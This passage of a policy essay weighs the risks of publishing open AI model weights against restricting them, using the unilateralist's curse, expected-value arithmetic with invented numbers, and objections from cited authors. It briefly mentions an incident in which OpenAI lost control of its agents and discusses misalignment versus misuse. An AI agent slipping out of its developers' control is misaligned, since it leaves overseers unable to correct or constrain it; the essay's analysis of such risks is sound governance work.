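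The calculation assumes that developers make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same tests and tend to make the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong release falls towards 10 per cent. But each developer's chance of error may be higher than 10 per cent, because a developer that expects to sell more chips or win customers by publishing will find it easier to believe that publication is safe.

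Developers could reduce the problem by sharing their evidence before anyone publishes. If they still disagree, each could require stronger evidence before publishing, because if all the others have refused, its own estimate is probably too high. They could also leave the decision to someone else, such as a legislature or a majority of the group, while remaining free to argue against it. If each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that three or more make the same mistake is below 1 per cent, compared with a 41 per cent chance that at least one does. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments on DNA until they could agree on safety rules at a conference the following year.

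Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse problem, in which any one member of a group can block something useful. Suppose a model is safe to publish, but five agencies must all approve it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is also 41 per cent. A law that gave many officials a veto would therefore restrict too much, for the same reason that free publication releases too much. The argument supports joint decisions, but it doesn't by itself favour restriction.

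A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who acted without permission have mostly improved the world. Its examples include the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. The post argues that society already discourages dissent in many ways and that a rule of conformity would discourage it further. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of the history and say it isn't clear that the past would have gone better if everyone had followed their principle. They add that people may remember successful rebels more easily than harmful ones.

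The post makes an exception for weapons technology, on the grounds that people already understand the dangers and well-meaning individuals cause little of the harm. That exception covers much of what worries opponents of open weights. But the claim about well-meaning individuals is doubtful for AI, because most developers who publish weights are well-meaning, and a criminal needs only one of them to misjudge the risk. One commenter replied that the curse may be good "until it suddenly isn't". Past mavericks usually made mistakes that others could survive and correct. A society can accept many such mistakes for the sake of one Semmelweis, but not if one of them is a catastrophe.

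People who fear concentrated power object, more convincingly, that a majority of five developers is still only a few people deciding for everyone. If they vote to keep their models private, they also keep their own advantage. The arithmetic of the curse assumes that everyone acts for the common good, so it doesn't show that a majority vote would protect the public from developers acting in their own interest.

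Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone whom the decision would affect. They also note that a vote among those able to act can be unfair in a less obvious way, because it leaves out people who could have gained the ability but chose not to. A laboratory that refused to build a frontier model because it thought the model was dangerous would have no vote on whether to publish one, so the remaining voters would be the people who were least worried.

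Saeri and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Their experts judged that AI users and the wider public are the most exposed to nearly all the risks, while developers of general-purpose models and the governments that regulate them carry most of the responsibility for preventing harm. The people placing the bet would therefore often lose less than the people who have no say in it. The mismatch is worse for concentrated power, because a developer or government could gain from it.

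A rule against imposing such a risk on people who haven't agreed to it would forbid both routes. A developer that publishes weights exposes billions of people to possible misuse without asking them, and a government that restricts publication likewise exposes them to possible domination. Unanimous consent is impossible, and future generations can't consent at all. But people can reasonably demand that those who decide answer to them, explain their reasons, and face someone who can overrule them.

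An elected legislature meets this demand better than a company, though only for its own citizens. Foreign users had no vote on the export order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, and Americans have no vote on whether a Chinese laboratory publishes a dangerous model. International agreement would make both decisions more legitimate, but it would take a long time, and companies are already deciding in the meantime.

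### Objections to calling it a wager

Many people would say this comparison is mistaken because the two dangers aren't opposed. A race between laboratories makes accidents more likely and also helps the winner dominate. If so, a good policy would reduce both *m* and *p*, and nobody would have to risk raising one to lower the other.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine the closely related question of whether making advanced AI obedient also makes it easier to misuse. They think it often does, since a dictator can't use AI to carry out a plan if it doesn't follow his orders. But they find many social measures that would lower the risks of both misalignment and misuse, or lower one without raising the other. Their examples include slowing the AI race, having outsiders assess models before release, making developers liable for harm, and requiring companies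 to know who their customers are. For that reason, they think such measures deserve more weight than narrow technical ones.

They are less hopeful about publishing weights. They are very uncertain about its overall effect on the two risks, but think it probably lowers one and raises the other in some realistic situations. So governments should first adopt the measures that reduce both risks, and will still have to decide whether to allow weights to be published.

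The dangers can also cause each other. A ruler who seizes power with badly aligned AI may lose control of it and cause an AI catastrophe. A serious attack with an open model might frighten the public into accepting permanent emergency powers, leaving a few people in control. Such links change the numbers in the formula. If frightened voters raised *p* for the open route from 3 to 5 per cent in the first invented case, the threshold would rise from 0.57 to 0.8. If carelessness at closed laboratories raised *m* for the restricted route from 8 to 11 per cent, the threshold would instead fall from 0.57 to 0.14.

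The trade-off disappears if one approach makes both catastrophes less likely. If openness does, as many of its defenders believe, everyone should support it, however bad they think tyranny is. The same goes for restriction. OpenAI's loss of control over its agents in July 2026 is some evidence that *m* is higher under restriction than its supporters had hoped, but it doesn't show that *m* would be lower with open weights.

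Another objection is that intermediate policies make the choice unnecessary. Asawa and Gonzalez write that if the public has to choose between unrestricted open weights and trusting a few private laboratories, society has already failed. Release tiers, delays and independent institutions are meant to prevent that failure. In the formula, each is another option with its own *m* and *p*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a well-designed system of tiers had an *m* of 9 per cent and a *p* of 5 per cent, while the two simple routes kept their values from the first case. The tiers would be better than openness for anyone who thinks rule by a few is less than 1.5 times as bad as an AI catastrophe, and better than restriction for anyone who thinks it is more than 0.2 times as bad. People with very different values could therefore agree on the tiers.

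A compromise can also be worse than both. A clumsy system with an *m* of 11 per cent and a *p* of 8 per cent wouldn't be the best choice at any ratio, because it would give up much of the benefit of openness and still leave most of its danger. Even the good system leaves a 14 per cent chance of disaster, so adopting it is still a bet, though a better one. Özcan and colleagues likewise don't expect their own tiers to guarantee perfect safety.

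Finally, some people think one of the dangers is negligible. Yann LeCun thinks this about human extinction, and others think it about a permanent AI dictatorship in a country with courts and elections. With only one danger to weigh, they don't see the choice as a wager. Howard's argument from two possible futures has a similar effect because it leaves out the danger of openness.

A danger is negligible here only if it is tiny compared with the other one, not just improbable. If all four probabilities in the first case were a hundred times smaller, the threshold would still be 0.57, because it depends only on the ratio of the differences.

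They also need to be very sure. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that publishing weights adds nothing to the chance of an AI catastrophe, but sees a 10 per cent chance that it adds 40 percentage points. On average, they expect it to add 4 points, as in the first case, even though they would sincerely call themselves unworried. The same is true of someone who is 90 per cent confident that restriction can't lead to tyranny. The experts in the Delphi study regarded neither risk as negligible and gave dangerous capabilities and centralised power fairly similar chances, though their estimates may not be reliable.

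Publishing a weaker model isn't a wager in this sense, because one can dismiss both catastrophes with that much confidence. But if a model could help someone start an epidemic or give its owner a decisive advantage, few people have good enough evidence to be so sure about either danger, and whoever decides whether to publish it is betting on behalf of everyone else.
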